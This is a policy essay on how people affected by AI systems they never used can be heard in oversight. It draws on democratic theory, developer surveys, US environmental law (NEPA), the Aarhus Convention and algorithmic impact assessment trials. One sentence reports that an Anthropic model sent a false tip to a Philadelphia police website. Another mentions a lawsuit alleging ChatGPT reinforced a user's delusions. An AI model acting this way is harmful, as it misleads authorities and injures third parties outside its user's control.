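# How people harmed by AI systems they never used can be heard in oversight

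## Who is affected by AI without using it, and why oversight misses them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect many people who never use them. A landlord's software can score a prospective tenant, and an image generator can make a picture of someone who has never opened the program. An affected non-user is a person who is affected by an AI system's output but did not operate the system or agree to its terms. Oversight of AI consists of the laws, agencies, courts and company procedures that keep such systems in check. An affected non-user could be heard before an organisation starts to use a system, through a complaint once the system is running, in court, or through a body that represents people in the same position. In practice, companies have built most of their channels for customers, and governments have built many of theirs for officials.

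Some people are affected by AI systems they never use because organisations use those systems to help make decisions about them. They include tenants, job applicants and benefit claimants. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued the screening company SafeRent over the scores its software gave them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) cites that scandal as evidence that the public needs to see more of how such systems work.

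Other people are harmed when they appear in a system's output. A woman has sued xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok made of her. A chatbot that falsely accuses a named person of a crime does similar damage.

Other people are harmed by a user of AI, or by an AI agent carrying out a task. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or filling in forms, with little supervision. The estate of a woman whose son killed her has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders.

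These people differ widely in what they know about their case and in whether they have dealt with anyone involved. A rejected tenant at least knows that she applied and that somebody turned her down. The subject of a generated image may have had no dealings with anyone involved, and the victim of a chatbot user may never find out that a chatbot was used.

### Roles, and channels that belong to users

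The provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the user is whoever operates it. In tenant screening, the software company is the provider, the landlord is the deployer, the leasing agent who reads the score is the user, and the applicant is the affected non-user. A consumer chatbot often has no deployer. The distinction between users and non-users can be unclear. A job applicant who records a video interview for a scoring system may have clicked "accept", but she cannot see the score, and her position is much closer to the rental applicant's than to a chatbot subscriber's.

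Policy frameworks recognise people who are affected by AI without using it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, notes that the framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates users from directly and indirectly impacted stakeholders. The review also warns that notice, consent and other protections for third parties can depend on how individual products and users implement them. For instance, if an assistant records a meeting, the other people in the room may have to rely on its user to tell them.

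The ordinary ways of holding a company to account are also designed for its users. A chatbot's feedback button appears under the answer on the user's screen, so someone the answer defames never sees the button. The terms of service are a contract between the provider and the account holder, and any complaints procedure in them is normally for the account holder. Only people who paid can get a refund. Customers can leave a bad product for a competitor, but a rental applicant rejected by screening software cannot cancel the landlord's subscription, and the landlord may be content with a product that rejects people. She can avoid landlords who use such software if she knows which ones do and can find a flat elsewhere, but doing so burdens her and hardly affects the vendor.

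AI agents widen the gap because the person who authorises an action may not be the person it affects. For example, a booking agent can cancel another passenger's trip. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, and recorded which safeguards a reader could identify. They found clear evidence of effects on third parties in 30 documents. Only one had a clear route for challenging an action and getting it reviewed, and it was a general proposal for designing AI that people can contest, not an account of a working agent. Another 28 had a partial route.

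The count is better evidence of what the field pays attention to than of what products contain, because one person did the primary coding, many of the papers were about other subjects, and companies may have procedures they do not publish. Any unpublished complaints procedures would still be of little use to outsiders who cannot find them.

People affected by a public body's AI system can complain to the government, but they often lack the facts they need. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using data up to September 2025. Fewer than one in five required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and 28 had independent oversight bodies.

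### The all-affected principle

The usual argument for including outsiders in oversight is democratic theory's all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian ("What touches all similarly must be approved by all") and note that many credit its contemporary use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl had governments in mind, but most contributors to the volume extend the principle to other decision-makers, including companies. A rival principle gives a say to the people bound by a government's laws. Neither the landlord nor the software company makes laws for a rental applicant, so that principle would do little for her, and her claim to a say has to rest on how their decisions affect her.

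The standard modern statement of the all-affected principle is the philosopher Robert Goodin's article "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). It also explains the main difficulty, which is that nobody can list the people affected by a decision until someone has made it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives the example of a choice between two options, one of which would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only those actually affected may take part, A alone is entitled to decide if the first option wins, and B alone if the second wins.

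Suppose, for example, that a landlord who uses a screening score is deciding whether to reject everyone who scores below 600 or everyone below 650. A future applicant with a score of 620 would lose the flat if the cutoff were 650, but with a cutoff of 600 she might get it ahead of another future applicant who scores 700.

Goodin's answer is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that this means giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He grants that this ideal is out of reach and asks which feasible arrangements would come closest to it. Lagerspetz objects that a principle that includes everybody sets no limit on whom to include, and that the reasons against asking the whole world may also be reasons against asking the whole country.

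Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether including people with nothing at stake does any harm. Goodin argues that such people would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudice and trivial interests, so a million bystanders can outvote the thousand people the decision affects. Lagerspetz's argument seems stronger. An open consultation on tenant screening, for example, would probably draw many landlords and homeowners but few renters with a past eviction.

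A weaker version of the principle may be enough for oversight. Fung and Gray list forms of influence weaker than a vote: a right to speak at a hearing, a representative such as a trade union, or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects of what they do. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire, which gives a reason to investigate when a decision is found to damage the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. For people who cannot take part at all, such as future generations, Goodin falls back on guardians in *Democratically Binding* (2011). Guardians must know those people's interests and be willing to act on them even when their own interests differ.

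Some people at risk from AI are easier to identify in advance than others. A city does not know next year's rental applicants by name, but it knows roughly who its renters are, and a tenants' union can speak for them in advance. With other harms, the group is much harder to define, because anyone with a photograph online could appear in a generated image, and a chatbot user could harm anyone.

Distance makes it harder for oversight to reach the people affected. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that living near one another was once a rough proxy for affecting one another, but is no longer a reliable one. A public hearing about a factory still relies on proximity, because the people who breathe the smoke live close enough to attend. But the people affected by a scoring product live wherever customers have bought it.

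### What AI developers report doing

Official guidance tells developers to involve the people their systems affect. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared that advice with practice. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, and found that 26 of the organisations recommended involvement as a way to rebalance decision power. They also surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten. They recruited 99 of the survey respondents through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on.

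Of these respondents, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, and 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, and 4% had involved members of the public. The following head counts are calculated from the percentages Kallina and colleagues give for their statistical tests.

| Group | Expected the system to affect it | Involved it | Involved it, among those who expected an effect |
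|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 of 130 | 75 of 130 | 60 of 97 |
| Affected non-users | 42 of 130 | 14 of 130 | 6 of 42 |
| General public | 37 of 130 | 5 of 130 | 3 of 37 |

Of the 42 respondents who expected their system to affect non-users, six had involved any. The other eight who reported involving non-users did so even though they did not expect their system to affect them, which suggests that some respondents read the categories loosely. Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between expecting an effect on a group and involving it, but with counts this small, the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

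Respondents' reasons for involving outsiders help explain the pattern. Only 11% did so to give a say to the people their system would affect, whereas 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% to make the product more usable. One interviewee who had raised a serious risk to a vulnerable group said management was willing to "do a bit" once bad press threatened the company's numbers. Outsiders also tended to be brought in late, for prototype and usability tests, when the system's purpose was already settled. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found a similar skew. Among outsiders, companies most often engage end users, domain experts and the workers who label training data, and they typically bring in users after finishing the core features.

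The survey shows what some developers say they do, but it cannot show what share of AI systems have makers who consult outsiders, because the systems were not a random sample. The respondents were 82% male, 84% lived in Europe, and more than three-quarters had at most three years' experience in AI. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so the sample probably leans towards people who care about it, and the true rate of involvement may be lower. The 32% is the developers' own estimate of whom their systems reach, and a developer who has never thought about outsiders will not report affecting any. Landlords and welfare offices may also consult people without the developer's knowledge. The survey also does not show whether consulting anyone would have changed the product.

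In regulated industries, 10 of 58 respondents had involved affected non-users, compared with 3 of 62 elsewhere. Legal pressure might explain this, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the possibility needs further study.

### Four questions for any route

A rule can mention people affected by AI without giving them any way to enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that the affected person can invoke. Its main example is North Carolina, whose framework for responsible AI use directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, the person who should have received it cannot use the framework to demand one.

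Gaikwad and colleagues test policies by asking whom a system affects, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the harm. Much the same test, put from the position of the affected non-user, serves for comparing consultations, complaints procedures and lawsuits:

- Does the person learn that an AI system played a part?
- Can the person get in, without being a user or a customer?
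- Must anyone answer?
- What can the person obtain?

A route can do well on one of these and fail on another. In 2024 a US federal memorandum told agencies to give people notice of AI, a way to opt out, human review and an appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues record that its replacement in April 2025 kept the appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, so a person may now be able to appeal an AI decision but have no reason to suspect that one was made. A complaints form that requires an account number excludes everyone without an account. A consultation may be open to everyone while the officials who run it are free to ignore the responses.

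A person harmed by an AI system may be able to obtain an explanation, a corrected record, a new decision, the removal of an image, money, or an order to change the system. These remedies do not all help the same people. By the time a rejected rental applicant wins anything, somebody else is probably living in the flat, so she may have to settle for money or a corrected score. An order to change how applicants are scored would mostly help people who have not applied yet.

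## What environmental law shows about consulting people before a decision

Environmental law has given outsiders a say before decisions are made for more than fifty years, so it offers a long record of what such consultation achieves. Much of it is modeled on the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed in 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study how a project will affect the environment and the people living in it before they approve the project. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2012, 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations had a similar law or had signed an international agreement on the subject.

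### How the procedure works

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". A federal action can be a dam that the government builds, a regulation, a plan for public land, or a permit for a private company. A company that wants to build a ski resort in a national forest comes under NEPA because it needs a federal permit. NEPA normally does not apply to a company that builds on its own land with no federal permit or money.

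The agency first decides how much study a proposal needs. Routine actions with little effect fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need no detailed review. If the effect is uncertain, the agency writes a short environmental assessment, and the project can go ahead if the assessment shows no significant harm. Only proposals likely to do significant harm need a full environmental impact statement. About 99% of reviews end without one.

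A full statement traditionally goes through five steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public and other agencies which effects and alternatives it should study. This step is called scoping.
2. It writes a draft statement that compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing.
3. It publishes the draft and takes comments. Government-wide rules in force until 2025 gave people at least 45 days.
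4. It revises the study and publishes a final statement with its responses to the comments.
5. After a waiting period, usually at least 30 days, it issues a record of decision, which sets out what it chose and any measures to reduce the harm.

Anyone could comment under those rules, and agencies had to seek comments from "interested or affected persons" in particular. In the final statement, the agency had to discuss and respond to any responsible opposing view that the draft had not adequately covered.

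People who think an agency broke the rules can sue if they have standing, normally under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. The judge reviews the agency's file to decide whether the agency acted unreasonably or without support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, one of the more common claims is that an agency failed to consider relevant information or comments. If the challenger wins, the court usually orders the agency to redo its study and sometimes halts the project in the meantime.

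### A duty to look and to answer

The main limit on what commenters can obtain comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service was considering a permit for a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, and circulated a draft environmental impact statement in 1982. The state's game department objected that the valley below was a critical winter range for the state's largest migratory deer herd. It estimated that the area had more than 30,000 mule deer and warned that the resort could cut the herd by over half. The Forest Service estimated a fall of up to 15%. It summarised the state's view in its final statement and recommended a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option it had studied.

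Four organisations, including a local citizens' council, challenged the decision. The appeals court agreed that the Forest Service needed a developed plan for protecting the deer and the valley's air before granting the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The agency had to discuss ways of reducing the harm, but it did not have to adopt any, and it could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose the whole herd.

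Stevens still expected the procedure to put pressure on agencies and thought it "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". It also gave early warning to the county, which could use zoning to control building on the private land where most of the damage would occur. He added that other laws can forbid a harmful choice outright. The Endangered Species Act, for example, bars federal agencies from actions likely to wipe out a listed species, but the mule deer were not on the list. Someone who designs a consultation for AI must likewise choose whether to require only an answer to the people consulted or also to limit the harm itself.

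### The record in numbers

The latest official figures on timing come from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on NEPA. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements. The median time from notice of intent to final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when 41% took two years or less. A few took far longer, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years. The figures leave out any work before the notice and the time between the final statement and the decision, which had a median of 2.8 months. They include pauses caused by the agency, the applicant or Congress.

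How often people sue depends on which reviews are counted. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours permitting reform, discusses a study of 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013, which estimated that about one in 450 NEPA decisions was challenged in court. But most of those decisions are routine exclusions that nobody would bother to challenge, and large projects end up in court much more often. Lee and Liu, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, found that nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that had completed full environmental impact statements were challenged in court.

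Agencies win most of these cases. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports permitting reform, covers a decade of appeals in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) and adds cases from the lower federal courts in *The Procedural Hangover* (2025). *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reviews a more recent year of appeals, and the law firm Carlton Fields counted rulings from the ten weeks after a major Supreme Court decision in May 2025.

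| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Agencies won about 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute | Over 1,400 cases in trial and appeal courts | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered the agency to fix it |
| Danko and colleagues | 31 appeals, 2025 | Agencies won 22, lost 3 and won in part in 6 |
| Carlton Fields | 17 rulings, 29 May to 6 August 2025 | Agencies won 14 and lost 3 |

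In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), the law professor Eric Biber argues that these numbers don't prove that most suits are frivolous. Success rates are weak evidence of the cases' merits without other information, such as what it costs to sue. Many suits also end without a ruling that would appear in the database the institute searched. Fear of a lawsuit may also lead an agency to improve a project that nobody then challenges, and counting lawsuits misses this effect. Biber would rather follow every proposed project of a given type, such as transmission lines, and see how many reach court.

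### Whether comments change decisions

There is much less evidence on whether participation changes decisions than on lawsuits. In *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) call the evidence of the environmental, social or economic impacts of such assessments "scant".

One way to look for an effect is to compare an agency's draft with its final decision. Emerson and colleagues describe two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Ruple and Capone (2016) examined 16 statements on oil and gas projects and found that the expected damage fell substantially between the draft and final versions. Ginger and Mohai (1993) analysed several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had little effect on agencies' decisions.

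Emerson and colleagues point to a difference that may explain the conflict. Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency that studies an oil and gas project also decides on it. If that is the reason, comments matter more when the people reading them have the power to change the plan.

Sixteen statements is a small sample, though, and comparing drafts cannot show who caused a change. Another agency may have insisted on it, or the agency's own biologists may have reconsidered. The comparison also misses any improvement an agency made before the draft because it expected criticism.

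In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, Thomas Beierle drew on 239 published case studies of public involvement in environmental decisions, which researchers had coded for more than 100 attributes. In most of them, he found evidence that participants had improved on the status quo and added new information, ideas or analysis. Beierle and Cayford used the same cases in *Democracy in Practice* and concluded that participation had improved environmental policy and educated the public.

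This is more encouraging, but there are two reasons for caution. Researchers probably write up unusual or successful processes more often than dull ones, and the cases include negotiations and advisory committees, which give people more influence than a comment period does. Beierle and Cayford also defined success broadly, using five goals: bringing public values into decisions, improving the quality of decisions, resolving conflict, building trust and informing people. A process could do well on the last three without changing the decision.

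Overall, the studies suggest that participation can improve a project and sometimes reduces the expected harm. They offer much less evidence that an ordinary comment period often changes the basic choice.

### Delay, organised opponents and unequal means

Delay is the most common complaint about NEPA. In the appeals that the Breakthrough Institute studied, an average of 4.2 years passed between the agency's study and the end of the case. The institute's main example in its later report is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce the risk of wildfire. An environmental group sued in 2013 over the threat to the northern spotted owl. A court halted the project in 2017 and lifted the halt in 2018 after the agency had done more work. An appeals court upheld the project in 2019. In 2020, before substantial work on the project had begun,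 the largest fire in California's history burned across the whole site.

The court halted the project because the Forest Service had not properly examined the effects on the owl or developed reasonable alternatives. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire. More generally, the Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes weakening NEPA, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay and that the vast majority of decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement. The 4.2-year average applies only to cases that reached an appeals court, and a lawsuit does not stop a project unless a judge orders it. The delay can still be serious for large, contested projects.

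Critics also object that a few organisations use the procedure to block projects they dislike. In the Breakthrough Institute's count, advocacy groups and other non-profits brought 72% of the appeals, and ten organisations brought 35% of the non-profits' appeals. But few individuals can pay for years of litigation, so a ban on organised challengers would leave most affected people with nobody to sue for them.

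Only 2.8% of the appeals concerned environmental justice, meaning whether a project puts extra burdens on poor or minority communities. That may mean that the groups with money to sue have different priorities from the people most affected, although a poor neighbourhood's complaint about smoke could also appear in the data only as an air pollution case.

Participation often comes late, too. By the time an agency publishes a draft, it usually has a preferred plan and a developer has spent money on it. In 1970, the Forest Service identified Sandy Butte as the best site in Washington for a major ski resort, twelve years before it asked the public to comment on the draft. Scoping is meant to bring people in earlier, and the agency also has to consider doing nothing. But if the agency consults people very early, while the proposal is still vague, they may not realise it will affect them.

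Some people are also better able than others to use the opportunity to comment. The objection about the deer came from a state agency with herd counts and an estimate of $3 million a year in lost business. A resident who had noticed fewer deer would have had trouble matching that evidence. Long impact statements make this worse. The one for an 88-mile railway in the 2025 Supreme Court case ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025).

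Agencies often write long environmental impact statements to protect themselves from lawsuits, as Saren (2025) notes in *Using AI in NEPA Review*. Court review makes agencies answer the people it is supposed to help, but it also encourages answers that few of them have time to read. Congress set page limits in 2023, and *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, links these limits to a modest reduction in the length of statements on energy projects.

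### The changes since 2025

The railway case was *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided 8–0 on 29 May 2025. A federal board had approved a line to carry oil out of north-eastern Utah. An appeals court faulted the board's study for paying too little attention to the drilling the line would encourage at one end and the refining at the other.

The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that the appeals court should have shown the board substantial deference, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in passages reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). It also held that a court does not always have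 to suspend an approval while the agency fixes a flawed study, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this was new. According to the law firm Fredrikson, Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues thought the result followed from earlier cases. The law professor Robert Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, complained that sweeping deference to agencies had suddenly become a "bedrock principle". Danko and colleagues found that agencies won nearly all of the dozen or so appeals decided in the rest of 2025. Agencies were already winning most cases, so it is hard to tell from so few rulings how much the decision changed. Its effect on people who live near a distant refinery is clearer. They can still send in comments, but the agency approving the railway need not study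 what the refinery will do to them.

The government also withdrew the common rules for NEPA reviews. The rules dated from 1978 and rested on an order President Carter had issued the year before. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality concluded that it no longer had the authority to keep the rules. The council published their removal in February 2025, effective that April. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

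The Council on Environmental Quality asked for comments on withdrawing the rules and received about 108,385, of which roughly 90,000 were form letters from organised campaigns. It replied to the main objections at length but changed nothing, which shows that people can get an answer without having any influence. Commenters complained that the process was meaningless because the removal took effect 15 days after comments closed. The council replied that the comment period had been adequate, but it also maintained that it had no discretion to keep the rules, in which case no comment about their value could have changed the outcome.

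NEPA is still in force, and agencies still have to write impact statements. Since 2023 the statute has required them to invite public comment when they announce one. But the 45-day comment period and the detailed duty to respond were in the withdrawn rules, so they now depend largely on each agency's own procedures. The council issued guidance and a template in September 2025, but Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* notes that the guidance is not binding. Carlton Fields expects the loss of binding requirements to make it harder over time for challengers to fault an agency's work.

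Agencies are still rewriting their NEPA procedures. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed its own changes in 2026, according to E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*. In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear another NEPA case, brought by a community group in Guam against the Air Force. Agencies had won all 18 of the Court's previous NEPA cases, according to Danko and colleagues.

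### The Aarhus Convention

A president could remove NEPA's common rules because they rested on a presidential order. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that binds the European Union and most European countries, gives similar rights a firmer legal basis. Under the treaty, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. People may take part in decisions on projects such as large factories and power stations, and must be able to do so early, "when all options are open". They may also go to court if an authority refuses them information or breaks the rules on participation.

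These rights support one another. People need the facts to comment usefully, and an authority has more reason to read their comments if they can challenge it for ignoring them. The convention also requires that court procedures not be "prohibitively expensive", and members of the public can complain to a committee that monitors whether countries comply.

The right to take part belongs to "the public concerned", which means people who are affected or likely to be affected by the decision, or who have an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements count as having an interest. Manitoba Eco-Network (2025), a Canadian environmental group, cites this definition and finds that most definitions of participants are similarly broad.

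The convention requires authorities to take "due account" of the outcome of public participation and to publish their decision with reasons, but they may still approve a project that the public opposes. Its participation rules apply to public authorities, so they cover a private company's decision only if the company needs official permission.

### What carries over to AI

The procedure carries over most easily to public agencies. A welfare office that plans to score claimants for fraud risk could publish a draft study, ask claimants and their advisers what it has missed, and answer them before it signs a contract. Algorithmic impact assessments borrow this idea. NEPA's three levels of review are also useful, because low-risk systems such as spam filters don't need public consultation.

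The first difficulty with private AI is that usually nothing triggers a consultation. NEPA affects the ski company because it needs a permit. A landlord in the US who buys screening software normally needs no official approval, and neither does the company that sells it, so at no point must anyone consult the applicants. A law would have to create such a point, for instance by requiring an assessment before a system goes on sale or before a deployer first uses it on people.

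It is also harder to notify the people an AI model affects than the people who live near a dam, because those affected by a model do not all live in one place. An organisation that uses the model can reach the people affected by that use more easily. For example, a city housing authority can write to everyone on its waiting list.

The approach in *Seven County* would be especially limiting for AI. Most harm from a model depends on what a separate deployer or user later does with it, and a developer could treat those choices as other people's projects. Under the older, broader practice, the Sandy Butte study examined smoke from wood stoves in private houses that other people might build, because the rules at the time required the Forest Service to look at effects beyond the resort. To be as broad, an AI law would need to state that reviews must cover foreseeable uses by others.

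Models also change after approval. A dam changes little once it is built, so one study can describe it for decades. But a provider may update a model several times in the 2.2 years that a typical impact statement took in 2024, and a landlord can change a cutoff score in an afternoon. NEPA partly addresses this problem through "tiering", in which an agency writes one broad study and then shorter ones for particular projects. CATF found that these follow-up assessments take less time than full statements. For AI, there could be a broad study of the model, a short one for each important use, and a new one after any change that could alter who is harmed. Someone would have to decide which changes are big enough to require a new study, and the company making the changes has an interest in saying that none are.

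AI is easier to assess than a dam in one respect. The Forest Service and the state could only estimate how many deer would die. Before screening software rejects anyone, a landlord or housing authority can run it on last year's applications and show tenants' groups whom it would have turned down.

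## Consulting affected people before an AI system is deployed

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written study of how an AI system will affect people, which an organisation carries out before using the system. Some assessments are purely technical, such as a test of whether the software makes more mistakes about one racial group than another. Others include consulting the people the system will affect. Like environmental reviews, these assessments may leave an organisation free to do what it had already planned.

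### The 2018 proposal

An early version came from the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that a public agency should take four steps before it commits to an automated decision system:

1. Publish its definition of such a system.
2. Disclose what each system is for, how far it reaches and when it will start.
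3. Assess the likely errors, bias and harm to communities, and plan how to deal with them.
4. Explain how outside researchers will be able to examine the system once it is running.

The public could then comment. A challenge period followed, when people could complain to an oversight body or a court that the agency had failed to disclose a system, let the vendor hide too much as trade secrets, or not dealt with a serious concern. This went further than NEPA, because Reisman and colleagues wanted challengers to be able to block a system that "fails to benefit affected communities".

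The assessment would apply no matter how the agency got the system. Police in New Orleans, for example, got a data analysis platform from the company Palantir for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Agencies would also have to renew their assessments, perhaps every two years, with new comment and challenge periods. But the proposal covered only public agencies, not private landlords or companies.

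### What current law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It probably would not apply to most private landlords unless their screening software counted as credit scoring.

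The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what it will do if that happens. It then sends the results to a regulator. The article does not require the deployer to consult the people affected or to answer them. Only Recital 96 mentions consulting them. It is part of the preamble, which explains the law without creating duties, and it says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

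European data protection law is slightly stronger. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that plans a risky use of personal data must carry out a separate assessment and seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though it does not have to reply to them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty in Article 27 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also let a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

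In the United States, the federal memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they use high-impact AI. It directs them to seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate, whereas the 2024 memorandum specifically directed them to consult affected communities. Neither memorandum gives commenters a right to a reply.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire before they launch a system and to publish the result. The questionnaire includes questions about consultation, but the directive protects affected people mainly after launch, through notice, explanations and ways to challenge a decision.

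### What trials found

Data & Society, another research institute in New York, has worked with a city, a charity and a company to try consulting people about AI systems. The trial in San José, California, was the most relevant to affected non-users. The city had mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove through one council district, and used the images to train software to spot potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

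*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes how the institute and the city's privacy office consulted community organisations. Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. The software also performed poorly. It identified lived-in RVs with about 70% accuracy and recognised lived-in cars correctly only 10% to 15% of the time, according to *Governing*, a magazine about state and local government.

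In 2024, while the assessment was still under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot. After a public outcry, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the pilot and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the software later detected potholes with 97% accuracy.

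Young and Kneese say the article did more than the assessment to get a response from the city. Their own institute ran the assessment, so they had no reason to play down its effect. The consultation may still have influenced what the city chose to do instead.

The other two trials concerned chatbots, and the organisers mostly consulted likely users. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) covers Zuzi, a chatbot that a South African charity built to give legal information to survivors of gender-based violence. The 27 people at the workshops included six survivors. The organisers had them write stories about a fictional survivor so they could criticise the chatbot without having to discuss their own cases.

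Participants warned that an abuser could monitor a survivor's phone. They also objected that telling a survivor to talk to someone she trusts assumes she has such a person. The charity promised modest changes but made no formal ones during the assessment of about four months. It may have made some later.

At workshops in San Francisco, 28 students tested Zenith, a spiritual wellness chatbot. They raised concerns about privacy, emotional dependence and what would happen to users in a crisis. But the company wanted to launch quickly, and according to Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025), it treated the workshops mainly as product testing. It continued planning features to keep people using the app. The workshops did not include the human psychics on the company's other platforms, who could lose work to the chatbot without ever using it.

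In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued that companies would behave this way, shaping assessments to suit their own aims, but that the documents could still help regulators and the public learn about the technology. Zenith's product manager did find the written results useful as leverage in internal arguments.

### Who has the power to refuse

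Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why consultation so often changes little. They studied 22 documents about three public systems in the United States. They argue that agencies decide in advance what kinds of comment they will record, and that these categories include questions about data security but not objections to the whole system. They call this the "legibility trap".

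One of Pandey and Saxena's cases is a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk. The county said community engagement was a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. But the participants named in its records were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no sign that families the tool would score had taken part.

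The county's later evaluation measured how accurate the tool was and whether it led to more investigations of Black families. It did not examine whether signs of poverty should count as signs of risk. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Metcalf and colleagues, 2021) had warned that assessors construct "impacts" that they can measure, and that these can differ from the harm people experience. For example, a parent's fear that asking for help might raise her score is harder to measure than an error rate.

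In Detroit, critics of police facial recognition were heard but arguably not answered. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on extending it in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it. One councilman justified his vote to keep it by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool, which did not address Petty's argument. This account comes from a local radio station's report, which may not include everything the council said.

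A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police define.

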